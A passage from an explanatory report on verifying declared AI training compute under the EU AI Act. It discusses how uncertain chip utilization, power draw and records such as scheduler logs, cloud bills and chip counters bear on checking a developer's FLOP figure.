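Utilization contributes most of the error when its range is wide and the other inputs are well known. As a rough calculation, suppose the analyst knows the chip count and the running time to within a factor of 1.3 each, and all errors are independent. If utilization is between 30% and 50%, the compute estimate is good to within a factor of about 1.6. If it is between 10% and 50%, that factor rises to 2.4, and most of the error comes from utilization. If the chip count is instead uncertain by a factor of three, the estimate is good to within a factor of 3.2 with the narrow utilization range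 and 4.0 with the wide one, so learning the utilization would help much less than learning the number of chips.

The argument that unknown utilization is a major source of uncertainty rests on the runs that the twofold rule leaves out. Beam's whole-run utilization was about a third of Llama 3's, and utilization in reinforcement learning can be several times lower still. The xAI memo suggests that even a company with hundreds of thousands of GPUs may use them poorly, although the memo's 11% utilization figure may be a fleet average.

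The disagreement is mostly about which runs to include. Utilization in well-run dense pretraining stays within a factor of two, so treating it as a minor uncertainty is fair there. But many recent large models are mixtures of experts with long reinforcement learning phases, so the wider range is safer for a new model when little is known about it.

### What power draw reveals

Electricity use is better evidence of the number of chips and hours than of utilization. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw as:

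power = chips × rated power per chip × 1.82 × 1.08

The factor of 1.82 covers the rest of the server, and the factor of 1.08, Epoch AI's value for 2025, covers cooling and other overheads at the site. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts after applying both factors. A cluster of 5,000 would draw 6.9 megawatts and use 16.5 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. Utilization doesn't appear in the formula, so an analyst can't work backwards from Epoch AI's power figures to find it.

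Measured power rises with utilization, but not by much. In Enskat and Wiesner's single-chip tests, MFU grew more than twentyfold between the smallest and largest batches, while power at the smallest batch was already about 60% of its level at the largest. If power rose in a straight line between those points, halving MFU from 36% to 18% would cut the chip's power draw by only about a fifth. An inspector would need measurements for the same chip model to interpret such a change. Chips at their power limit also lower their clock speed, so two runs with the same power draw can do different amounts of arithmetic. Recomputation also uses electricity without adding to the training FLOP.

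A power record could still expose a false declaration. If a developer declared 5,000 H100s for 100 days and the site used 33 gigawatt-hours, the declared chips could account for only half of it. A reading of 12 gigawatt-hours would be ambiguous, because it could mean fewer chips or a lighter load. A detailed power trace might also show when training stopped, which would help in estimating goodput. Erben and colleagues suggest using energy data to infer chip-hours for an additional estimate. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

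### Records for checking a declared figure

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand a developer's technical documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of the chips allocated to each training phase, the utilization achieved, the training time, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. An inspector would also want the token count and some evidence from outside the company:

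| Record | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and token counts for each phase | The FLOP the model required | A phase the developer leaves out |
| Job scheduler logs | Which chips worked on the model, and when | Chips at another site |
| Step times and checkpoint history | MFU, stoppages and repeated steps | Work outside the logged job |
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours, from an independent company | Chips rented elsewhere or owned by the developer |
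| Chip counters | An upper limit on the arithmetic | How much was recomputation or other work |

Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so complete logs for every chip would be unwieldy in the largest clusters. They suggest accepting averages for chip participation, utilization and running time. Cloud records are legally harder to obtain because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

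Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for 100 days on the 5,000-chip cluster, which implies a whole-run utilization of 18.5%. That is believable for a mixture-of-experts model but suspiciously low for a large dense one. The inspector then learns that counters averaged 35% in BF16, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Recomputing the whole forward pass would explain a quarter of that and leave 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 40% more than the developer declared. That excess might be padding, repeated steps or another job on the same chips, and the inspector should be able to tell which from the scheduler logs and checkpoint history.

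Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the hardware and architecture estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That limit is too lenient once the inspector has measured utilization, because a developer could declare a tenth of its real FLOP and just pass. Honest estimates from good records should agree to within the Commission's 30%. Without measured utilization, a developer near the threshold can claim low utilization to stay below it, and an outsider who knows only the number of chips and days can't prove otherwise.
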